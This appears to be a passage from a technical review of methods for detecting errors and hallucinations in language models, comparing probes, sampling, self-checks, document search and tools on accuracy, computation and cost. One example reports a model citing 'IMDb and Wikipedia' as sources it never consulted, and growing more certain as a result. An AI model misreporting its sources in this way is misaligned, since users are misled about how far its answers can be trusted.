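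That result measures correction rather than detection. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tested detection directly and found that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after similar training. They also became better at judging another model's solutions, so they had learned more than the quirks of their own writing. But this kind of training teaches a way of checking, which can't supply a fact the model never learned.

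### What is known about frontier models

Lu and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all got their results from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. There are fewer tests of frontier models from 2026, and most cannot include hidden states, but they show some of the same weaknesses.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock-market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, but it accepted the right score in 80% of cases and rejected an altered one in 88%. A model can therefore recognise facts that it can't reliably recall. However, the researchers altered the scores at random, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it has already rated as plausible.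 When Song and colleagues had models check their own answers to factual questions, Qwen2 models of every size gained less than 1 point.

When a model had almost no knowledge of a topic, its answers to the checking prompt didn't reveal this. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, declined most requests to recall the less widely reported facts, but it never declined to judge a proposed answer, and its judgments were no better than guesses. More reasoning didn't supply the missing facts. At a higher reasoning setting, the full GPT-5.4 accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's results changed little.

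Models also have trouble rejecting outdated facts. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and then on new versions with different answers. The models began to write the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they approved both the new and the old. The frontier models showed a milder form of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

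Using a frontier model from another company as a checker helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false stock price 3.3 times as often as they would have with independent errors, and the same false basketball score 2.3 times as often. Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *HALLMARK*, also found correlated errors in an analysis of more than 350 models. According to Song's summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that were both wrong on one set of benchmarks chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Tan and colleagues found low overlap, but the two studies count shared errors differently, and the multiple-choice questions behind the 60% figure allow only a few wrong answers.

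Song, who was not involved in *Mind the Gap*, also had models review 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, into which 150 errors had been deliberately inserted. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 43% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, not clearly fewer than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Opus pair because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Opus may also have been scored too low, because many of its reviews were in English and had to be matched to an answer key in Korean.

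Reviewing a mathematical proof depends less on memory, and the gap between open and frontier models on this task was moderate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) scored models by averaging the share of sound proofs they accepted and the share of flawed ones they rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for the open Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the smaller models accepted more flawed proofs. One prompt wording lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%, so the prompt could matter more than the model.

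Frontier models also state their confidence inaccurately on questions near the limit of their ability. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The calibration errors of GPT-5.2 and of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were between 40 and 55 percentage points on the original set and between 32 and 46 on the corrected set. Faulty items therefore accounted for part of the measured error, but the remaining error is still far too large for anyone to take the models' stated confidence literally.

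### Where outside resources still depend on a model

Detectors that check documents usually rely on a language model to split the answer into claims, write the search queries and read the results. Mistakes at these stages compound. If the model extracts 95% of the false claims, finds useful evidence for 80% of those and reads it correctly 90% of the time, the detector catches about 68% of the false claims. The model needs to search and read well, which may be easier than knowing every subject. It must still judge which of several retrieved answers is right, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

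The documents may also contain the generator's mistake. A search for the claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal could return the same blogs that Tan and colleagues suspect of causing the error. A model that hasn't learned the answer then has to choose between those blogs and a source that names magnesium.

Tools leave a similar gap, because someone has to choose what to test. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. Such an agent can check its work by compiling its program, running tests on it or inspecting the files it has produced. The researchers recreated the state of the computer at the point when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official tests, and compared the results with those of the agent's own checks. They tested ten models on 89 tasks,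 with three runs each.

The agents almost always checked their solutions, but on average their checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, though that is about 20 points higher than the 32% for all first solutions. The gain for the four strongest models was 15 to 18 points, whereas Lu and colleagues had found almost none when strong reasoning models checked themselves without tools. Different tasks may explain part of the contrast, but running a program also gives a model information it can't get by rereading its answer.

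Yet the stronger agents caught a smaller share of their own errors. Checks by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 exposed 49% to 58% of wrong solutions, while those by six weaker Qwen models exposed 63% to 72%. The weaker models probably made more errors that any test run would reveal, such as programs that failed to compile. The stronger models may also have tested parts of their work before completing a solution, and the study did not count those checks. The figures are somewhat noisy because language models classified the outcome of each check, and their labels fully matched human-reviewed ones in only 77% to 87% of a small sample.

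An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding. Suppose the task is to sort records from newest to oldest, but the agent writes both its program and its test for the opposite order. The program will pass, and the error will go undetected even though the computer ran the test correctly. A test written by the person who set the task would catch it.

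## Reasoning tasks and knowledge tasks

A detector that works well on arithmetic may be useless for historical dates, because the evidence of an error comes from a different source. In a reasoning task, such as a logic puzzle or a word problem, the question contains nearly everything a checker needs. In a knowledge task, the answer depends on a fact that the question leaves out, so the checker must have learned that fact or look it up.

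### Why checking can be easier than solving

Solving a Sudoku may take many false starts, but checking a completed one takes little effort. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the solver kept the original numbers.

3SAT, a standard problem in logic, has the same property. The solver is given a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true" and must make each variable true or false so that at least one condition in every clause is met. With 20 variables, there are about a million combinations (2²⁰), but checking one of them against 90 clauses takes at most 270 look-ups. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but if the solver answers that no solution exists, nobody knows a method that can always check that answer quickly.

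Checking a matrix product by recomputing it takes as much work as solving the problem. Freivalds' algorithm is a faster way to check whether A × B = C. It picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Bx) = Cx. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so its chance of passing ten tests with independently chosen vectors is less than one in a thousand. For n × n matrices, each test takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, which is far fewer when n is 100 but no fewer when n is 3. A language model checking a small product will probably just recompute it.

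Checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Recognizing a fact is somewhat easier than recalling it, as GPT-5.4's results with basketball scores showed, and a wrong answer may contradict something else the checker has learned, such as the year a treaty's signatory died. But a model that has never learned the date of a treaty can't derive it from the question.

Lu and colleagues found a matching pattern when they split the results of their solver-and-verifier study by task. Verifiers produced larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and exam questions from MMLU. Matrix multiplication was not among the high-gain tasks either. The order was the same for self-checks and for checks by other models, although self-checks produced little gain on any task. They explain the mathematics results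 by noting that GSM8K and AIME require only school mathematics, whereas verifying an answer in the knowledge tests takes the same specialised knowledge as giving it. They treat AIME as an outlier, possibly because some models had trained on similar problems.

The test format may also contribute, because the knowledge benchmarks are all multiple-choice. Two wrong models guessing among three wrong options will agree a third of the time. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they would almost never agree by chance. A verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers will therefore accept more wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, whatever the subject. But format can't be the whole explanation, because matrix multiplication has no answer options. Song and colleagues also saw the contrast between Sudoku and factual questions, using different models.

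### Two wrong answers

An invented example shows what this means for each kind of detector. A shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 150 pencils. The model writes that 17 × 24 = 398, subtracts 150, and answers that 248 are left. The product should be 408 and the answer 258. The same model then gives 1492 as the year in which Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The correct year is 1494; 1492 was the year of Columbus's first Atlantic voyage. Suppose the model makes the multiplication error in one attempt out of five but gives the wrong date every time. The table shows the results expected from how each detector works, not the results of a test.

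| Detector | Multiplication slip | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A dip at "398" if the model came close to writing "408" | No dip, because the model gives "1492" a high probability |
| Probe on the generator's hidden states | Possibly a signal at the wrong product | A weak signal at best, because the states resemble those for a correct date |
| Prompted judgement | The model can multiply again and get 408 | The model relies on the same wrong date and approves it |
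| Sampling agreement | Most new samples give 258 | Every sample gives 1492 |
| Second model's hidden states | A signal if the second model multiplies well | A signal if the second model has learned the right date |
| Documents | Nothing, because no encyclopedia mentions these pencils | An encyclopedia gives 1494 |
| Calculator | 17 × 24 = 408 | Nothing to calculate |
| Trained verifier | A low score for the first step if the verifier trained on mathematics | A low score only if the verifier has learned the date |

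A detector can still miss the slip, depending on how it combines its signals. Suppose the solution has 60 tokens and the model gives 59 of them a probability of 0.98 but the wrong product only 0.5. The average log-probability corresponds to 0.97 per token, barely below the 0.98 of a solution without the dip. A detector that uses the lowest probability would give the solution a score of 0.5. A probe placed at the end of the solution may also miss the slip, because the model goes on to subtract 150 from 398 correctly and the end may look normal.

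Mathematical errors can be harder to catch than this. If the model misreads the pencil problem in the same way every time, neither sampling nor a calculator will expose the mistake. Wrong dates can also be easier to catch, because a model that has to guess the date of the treaty may give different years when sampled again.

### What happened on 17 datasets

OpenHalDet, the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia to tool use. They ran the full comparison on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. "Text only" covers stated confidence and comparisons of sampled text. "Probabilities" covers token scores, P(True) and the sampling methods that weight samples by likelihood, including semantic entropy. The last column is SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, which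 had the highest overall average of all the detectors.

| Type of task | Text only | Probabilities | Hidden states | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved passages | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics (2 datasets) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Scientific theorems | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
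| Code (2 datasets) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Tool use | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The family averages are close together, and which family is best depends on the task and the model. Individual detectors vary more: a probe trained to predict semantic entropy averaged 0.78 over all datasets on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that fuller access to a model raises the best performance a detector can reach but does not guarantee better detection. On each of the four models, the best hidden-state detector beat the best detector of any other kind by 0.04 to 0.06 on average, but the weakest hidden-state detectors, such as the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, averaged only about 0.57 to 0.60.

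Besides access to hidden states, the best hidden-state detectors had the advantage of training on labelled answers to the same dataset, which the text and probability methods lacked. EigenScore uses hidden states without any training, by measuring how widely they spread across repeated samples. Its average was lower than that of plain perplexity on all four models. Labels therefore probably account for much of the best detectors' higher scores. They aren't sufficient, though, since one of the supervised probes averaged only about 0.60.

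The broad categories also group together questions that models get wrong for different reasons. The next table gives separate results for ordinary trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K), again averaged over the four models.

| Detector | Trivia | Misconceptions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
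| P(True) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language-inference version | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Every detector did best on trivia rather than on the word problems, so reasoning is not always easier to check. This is probably because most of these detectors measure uncertainty and don't work through the problem again. Small models have to guess many trivia answers, and the guessing shows in their probabilities and samples. Common misconceptions are more like the wrong date in the example above, because a model may have read them many times. The same gap appeared in a smaller test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where P(True) scored 0.86 on trivia and 0.65 on misconceptions.

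SAPLMA's performance drops less on the misconceptions, but it was trained on labelled examples of such questions, so it may partly have learned which topics tend to get false answers. A better test would use a different set of misconceptions.

Semantic entropy performs close to chance on the word problems, probably because of how this version groups the samples. It compares whole written solutions, and two correct ones may differ so much in their steps that the language-inference model puts them in different groups, even though both give 258 as the answer. Someone who uses sampling on mathematics should extract the final answers and compare only those.

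The weaker results in OpenHalDet are less reliable than they look. Like Orgad and colleagues, Li and colleagues reversed any score that ranked the test answers backwards, so no result is below 0.5. This matters most in small tests. The HumanEval set of programming problems had only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, so a detector that guessed at random would score about 0.59 on average under this rule. The 95% interval for SAPLMA on that set ran from 0.56 to 0.94.

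The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers against references, even programs, which the researchers could have run instead. It may therefore have marked a correct but unusual program as wrong, or a plausible program with a bug as right. Such errors could explain some of the low scores for code.

### How step-by-step reasoning can hide an error

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, makes many answers more accurate. It can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) first tests this on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer options to detect errors. The table gives results without reasoning and with a simple step-by-step prompt.

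| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

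Once the model has written its reasoning, that text largely determines which option comes next. A high probability for option B then shows that B follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the DeepSeek model's entropy over the options fell by 93%. The AUROC may also fall because reasoning probably corrects many answers the model was unsure about, which were the easiest errors to detect.

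Reasoning can leave the user with fewer undetected errors even if it lowers the detector's AUROC. Per 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions, Llama made about 95 errors without reasoning and 23 with it. A detector would have to catch 76% of the errors made without reasoning to leave only 23 undetected.

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors on open-ended questions and news summaries, using four models and three kinds of step-by-step prompt. They labelled the answers in two ways, by matching the text to the reference and by comparing the meaning. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), compared with the roughly half expected if prompting made no difference. The next table shows the number of declines for seven of the detectors, out of 48 comparisons for each detector and type of label.

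| Detector | Declines with text labels | Declines with meaning labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 41 | 23 |
| In-context sharpness, computed from activations | 41 | 27 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompted version | 40 | 28 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language-inference version | 35 | 21 |
| Hidden-state score from LLM-Check | 26 | 27 |
| EigenScore | 20 | 28 |
| Attention score from LLM-Check | 18 | 23 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation declines most and that methods based on repeated samples decline less. The counts only partly support this. The prompted version of SelfCheckGPT declined often, but judging by the overall total, the eighth detector, the model's stated certainty, declined in only 42 of 96 comparisons. The counts also don't show how large each decline was.

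The type of label makes a bigger difference. Across the seven detectors, AUROC fell in 66% of comparisons with text labels and in 53% with meaning labels. Janiak and colleagues found that word overlap penalises long answers. Step-by-step prompts tend to produce long answers, so text labels may have created part of the effect. Meaning labels also have problems. On one dataset, Llama's accuracy under meaning labels was 77% with one step-by-step prompt and 39% with another, while under text labels it was 37% with both. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because their labels are unambiguous.

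One example shows how reasoning can mislead a self-check on a question of fact. Before naming the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first, a model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". It had consulted neither, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The right film, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of the 15 samples drawn for one detector and 1 of the 20 drawn for another, so these sampling methods still had some disagreement to measure.

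### Facts inside a chain of reasoning

Many practical questions require both recall and reasoning. Suppose someone asks how many years passed between the Treaty of Tordesillas and the union of Spain and Portugal under one king. The treaty was signed in 1494 and the union began in 1580, so the answer is 86. A model that dates the treaty to 1492 will answer 88. A calculator will confirm that 1580 − 1492 = 88, and a verifier that checks only whether each step follows from the last will pass the solution. A search for the final answer may find nothing, because few documents state the interval. To catch the error, a detector has to extract the treaty's date from the middle of the solution and look it up.

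*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks and found that step-by-step prompting significantly reduced errors in 86% of comparisons. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. If this is typical, checking each medical fact against a textbook will miss most of the errors. For example, if 68 of 100 errors are in the reasoning, and this check catches 10% of those and 80% of the other 32, it would catch about 32 errors in total.

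The 64% share probably depends heavily on the tasks. In one part of the study, seven annotators with medical training assessed what models wrote about 20 published case reports. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. A case report supplies most of the facts about the patient, so gaps in knowledge are less likely to cause errors than when a model answers from memory. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also urges caution about the figure because it comes from a single study and dataset.

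Results differed on exam questions. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 253 wrong answers by frontier models to Spanish specialty exams for health professionals. A Claude Opus model classified 39% of them as knowledge gaps and 27% as reasoning errors. Errors by GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting were more often reasoning errors or confusions between similar options. No clinicians checked these labels, and their agreement with a second Claude model's labels was only moderate (a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

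The types of error models make can vary by task, even within one benchmark. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* classified 11,909 errors in open-ended answers. Invented content made up 64% of the errors when models wrote medical text, but 23% when they answered knowledge questions. In complex medical reasoning, 96% of the errors were omissions of key points, which leave no false claim to check.

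It is also hard to tell a reasoning error from a knowledge gap by reading the answer. If a model recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, it may never have learned about the danger, or it may have failed to apply what it had learned. One test is to ask separately whether the drug is safe for people with kidney disease. A correct reply would suggest a reasoning error, which a self-check that isolates the relevant facts might expose. If the reply is also wrong, the detector needs a document or a better-informed model.

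Checking claims one at a time can miss a mistake in how they relate. In the case reports, one model described simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another. A detector that splits such an account into separate facts may find support in the record for every event and still accept the wrong sequence. To catch the mistake, it has to check the order against the record as a separate claim, such as "the fever began before the first dose".

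## What detection costs and how it scales

Detectors take work to prepare, use computation on each answer and make the user wait, and some also need access to the model's weights or probabilities. A probe on hidden states adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires labelled data and a model whose internals the user can read. A web search works with any model but costs money for every claim.

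### Preparation, and when to repeat it

Most of the work in preparing a probe is labelling. If a person needs three minutes to judge an answer, 2,000 labels take 100 hours. Harder material takes longer. The experts who marked olympiad proofs for Pandit and colleagues spent about 16 minutes on each step. Training takes little work by comparison. For a related kind of probe, *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that moving to another model would cost a few dollars in fees and take several GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

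A probe trained on too few labeled answers can do little better than chance. When Li and colleagues measured the resources needed to run the detectors in OpenHalDet, they used at most 100 answers per dataset, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA, the probe that did best in their full benchmark, had an average AUROC of 0.58 in this test, while perplexity, which needs no labels, had 0.77. These figures are rough because each test set had only about 20 answers.

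Some preparation has to be repeated when the user switches to another model or subject.

| Detector | After a change of model | After a change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | New answers, labels and training | New labels and training for the new type of question |
| Prompted judgement | New threshold | New threshold, perhaps a new prompt |
| Sampling agreement | New threshold | Perhaps a new way to compare answers |
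| Probe on a second model | New test; often no retraining | New labels and training |
| Documents | New test; the index stays | A new collection and index |
| Tool | New test | Often a new tool |
| Trained verifier | New test and threshold | Often new labels and training |

A hosted model can change without getting a new name. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 as a citation checker in May and September 2026, through the same intermediary service. It wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May and 15% in September. Anyone using a hosted model as a checker therefore needs to keep some labelled answers and regularly retest the model on them.

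### A worked example

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters writes a 400-token answer to a 100-token question. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so the model performs about 16 billion operations per token and 6.4 trillion for the whole answer. The table shows how much computation each detector adds.

| Detector | Extra operations | Compared with writing the answer |
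|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one state of 4,096 numbers | About 8,000 | A billionth |
| The same probe on all 400 tokens | 3.3 million | Half a millionth |
| Second model with 3 billion parameters, reading 500 tokens | 3 trillion | 0.5 times |
| P(True), reading 500 tokens | 8 trillion | 1.25 times |
| Self-check, reading 500 tokens and writing 300 | 13 trillion | 2 times |
| Ten more samples | 64 trillion | 10 times |

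Checking an answer against documents adds fees as well as computation. If the answer contains 20 claims and the detector runs one search for each at $0.025, the searches cost $0.50.

This calculation leaves out reading the original question, comparing samples, reading search results, and attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. It also assumes that every new sample is as long as the first answer. The number of operations is only a rough guide to running time, because a model can process the tokens it reads in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. Reading the 500 tokens in a self-check therefore usually takes much less time than writing the other 300.

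### Measured running times

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using one H800 graphics processor. The table averages the results over four datasets.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Extra calls per answer | Extra tokens written per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 1 | 3 |
| P(True) | 173.9 | 1 | 68 |
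| SelfCheckGPT, language-inference version | 441.1 | 5 | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 | 224 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 452.9 | 5 | 224 |
| SAR | 5.1 | 5 | 224 |

Generating extra tokens accounts for nearly all of the differences in running time. Beyond the 4.5 seconds that perplexity takes, most detectors that make extra calls take 19 to 25 milliseconds per token generated. Comparing the samples adds little time, only 0.07 seconds per answer for semantic entropy. P(True) is slow here because this version, unlike the original, generates 68 tokens.

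The times in the last two rows of the table are misleading. SAR, which weights samples by how similar they are in meaning, also requires five extra answers, so it can't take only 5.1 seconds. It probably reused samples that the researchers had already stored. The time for the probe that predicts semantic entropy is misleadingly high. The probe needs the samples only for training, and then scores an answer in about a millisecond. Most of its 452.9 seconds is preparation done once for each model.

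Other measurements confirm that probes add little time. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) reports that detection took 0.013 seconds for every 0.64 seconds a 14-billion-parameter model spent writing, or about 2%. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), five probes of different designs took 0.15 to 5.62 milliseconds per answer when run in batches, while writing took 4.33 seconds. By contrast, Hussain and Kantarcioglu put the ten extra calls for SelfCheckGPT on a 70-billion-parameter model at about ten minutes of GPU time per question. A well-tuned server would probably be much faster, since a minute per call is slow for short answers.

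### Why one study found probing expensive

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports how much computation Gemma-2-9B needs with each detector, relative to an ordinary run without one. It lists perplexity at 1.1 times the ordinary run, the paper's own method at 2.3, SelfCheckGPT with five sampled answers at 5.0, and probing all 42 layers at 7.2.

The high figure does not apply to ordinary probes. A linear probe on all 42 layers needs about 300,000 operations per token, while the model itself needs about 18 billion. But Chen and colleagues first pass each hidden state through a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns its 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, nearly all of them zero. Each feature is meant to represent a single concept. The autoencoder needs about 0.94 billion operations per token at each layer. For the 13 layers in their method, that comes to about 0.7 times the computation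 needed to run the model, close to the 0.8 they report.

For all 42 layers, the same calculation gives 2.2 times the computation needed to run the model, for a total of 3.2. Arithmetic thus explains only about a third of the increase from 1 to 7.2. Much of the rest may be time spent moving autoencoders in and out of memory, since Chen and colleagues loaded them one layer at a time. They also attribute 0.5 to the final probe, which has only 100 inputs and needs a few hundred operations, so that figure must be mostly overhead too. Elsewhere in the paper, they list SAPLMA, which reads one layer without an autoencoder, at 1.3.

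Their method also takes more preparation than an ordinary probe. Choosing layers and features and training the probe took about 8 GPU-hours, using autoencoders that other researchers had already published for Gemma. A model without published autoencoders would need them trained first.

### The cost of limited access

Someone without access to a model's hidden states can prompt the model again, check its answer against an outside source, or have an open model read the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues' detector does the last of these, so its main computation at run time is one pass of the open model over the text. If that text includes retrieved passages, reading them can take more computation than reading the answer. In the worked example, adding 3,000 tokens of passages raises the 3-billion-parameter open model's computation from 3 trillion operations to 21 trillion.

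People who run their own model can store its hidden states and score them with a probe later, without the model. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that P(True) and SelfCheckGPT need the full model in memory during the check.

Storing hidden states can take a lot of space. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* reports 24 megabytes for a 96-token text when all 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model are kept. A 400-token answer would need about 100 megabytes, and a million such answers about 100 terabytes. Keeping one layer's state for one token takes only 8 kilobytes per answer, or 8 gigabytes for a million answers, so it is better to choose the layer and token before storing anything.

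### Longer answers and more traffic

If the answer in the worked example doubles to 800 tokens, a probe on one state takes the same amount of computation. Generating ten more samples takes twice as much, as does searching if the number of claims also doubles. The work of checking each step separately can more than double. If the original answer has ten steps and the checker rereads the question and full answer for each one, it reads 500 tokens each time, or 5,000 in total. If the longer answer has 20 steps, the checker reads 900 tokens each time, or 18,000 in total. A server can avoid much of this work by storing and reusing its computation for the text that the prompts share.

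The number of comparisons between samples can also grow faster than the number of samples. Ten samples form 45 pairs and 20 samples form 190, although a method that groups answers as it goes needs fewer comparisons. SelfCheckGPT compares every sentence with every sample, so a 20-sentence answer and ten samples require 200 comparisons. Comparisons usually take much less computation than generating the samples, but they account for more of the total when the samples are short.

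Heavy traffic favours detectors with a high preparation cost and a low running cost:

cost per answer = preparation cost / number of answers + running cost

If it costs $200 to prepare a probe and a tenth of a cent to run a self-check, the probe becomes cheaper after 200,000 answers. For a service that handles 50,000 answers before it changes models, the self-check is cheaper.

### How long the user waits

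A detector's delay depends on when it can start and how much work it does. A probe can give its score almost as soon as the answer ends. New samples need only the question, so a server with spare capacity can write them alongside the answer, and ten more samples may add little delay. On a busy server, however, they take up capacity that other users need. Running two detectors at once has a similar problem. Rathmayr and colleagues estimated the delay as that of the slower detector, but when they ran both together, the delay was 1.33 times their estimate.

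A self-check can't start until the answer is finished. At 20 milliseconds per token, writing 400 tokens takes 8 seconds, and a 300-token check adds another 6. If the software shows the answer as the model writes it, the user may read a mistake before the warning appears. If it holds the answer until the check is done, the user sees nothing for 14 seconds.

A probe that scores every token can flag a possible error while the model is still writing. The probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does this and uses the highest token score as the score for the whole answer. The report measures the probe's effect on the wait for the first token and the gap between tokens, at several levels of traffic. An average over a whole answer would miss a delay that occurs only on a busy server.

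### What it costs to look things up

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles and used a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with web search to check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. About two thirds of the checking cost, 11.46 cents, was for searches, with fewer than five per article at 2.5 cents each. The rest was for the agent's reading and writing, a cost the researchers estimated from the length of its transcripts.

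Checking articles by Grok-4.1-Fast cost 169 times as much as writing them, compared with 3.6 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of this difference comes from the cost of writing, which ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents across models. The ratio will therefore rise as writing gets cheaper, even if the cost of checking stays the same. The articles were deliberately deceptive, so checking ordinary answers may take fewer searches.

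Citations cost much less to check. The table shows prices and delays that Kim and colleagues estimated or measured for HALLMARK. The last column is calculated from each checker's detection and false-alarm rates, for 1,000 references of which 20 are fabricated.

| Checker | Estimated price per 1,000 references | Median delay per reference | References a person must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | $0 | Not recorded | 66 |
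| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no lookup | At least $0.38 | 1.1 s | 108 |
| GPT-5.1, no lookup | $1.55 | 2.0 s | 420 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no lookup | $3.00 | 7.3 s | 176 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | $5.61 | 9.2 s | 488 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | $13.25 | 9.6 s | 442 |

The prices for models without lookups assume 600 input tokens and 80 output tokens at May 2026 list prices. Kim and colleagues timed GPT-5.1 with database searches on a different set of references from the others, so its delay is only roughly comparable.

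All of these prices are small next to the cost of human review. If a person takes two minutes per flagged reference and earns $30 an hour, each flag costs $1 to review. Reviewing the flags from GPT-5.1 without lookups then costs $420, while running the model costs $1.55. Sonnet without lookups is almost twice as expensive to run, but its flags cost $244 less to review. Kim and colleagues tested four small local models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each wrongly flagged at least 94% of real references, so a person would still have to check almost every reference.

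### When an expensive check pays

A check is worth its price if it prevents more loss than it causes in fees and review. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. If a check costs c, reviewing a flag costs h, and a missed error costs L, the check pays when

p × d × L > c + h × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a document check that costs $0.50 per answer catches 60% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. If a reviewer charges $1 per flagged answer and corrects every error flagged, the check saves money when a missed error costs more than about $21. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold is about $101, because the user pays for the same number of checks but catches fewer errors.

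The comparison changes if a probe that costs almost nothing to run can catch 40% of the errors with the same false-alarm rate. For every 100 answers, replacing the probe with the document check catches one more error and costs $51, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than $51. Using the document check only on answers that the probe rates as suspicious would cost less, but it would miss errors that the probe rates as safe.

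The formula also assumes that a reviewer is always available, so Kim and colleagues treat review capacity as a separate limit. They recommend a checker with few false alarms for a conference with few fabricated references and little reviewer time. They favour one that catches more fabrications when a miss is far more serious, or when enough people can review the extra flags. A reviewer with time to check 100 references could check all 66 flagged by bibtex-updater, but fewer than a quarter of those flagged by GPT-5.1.

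## Choosing and combining detectors

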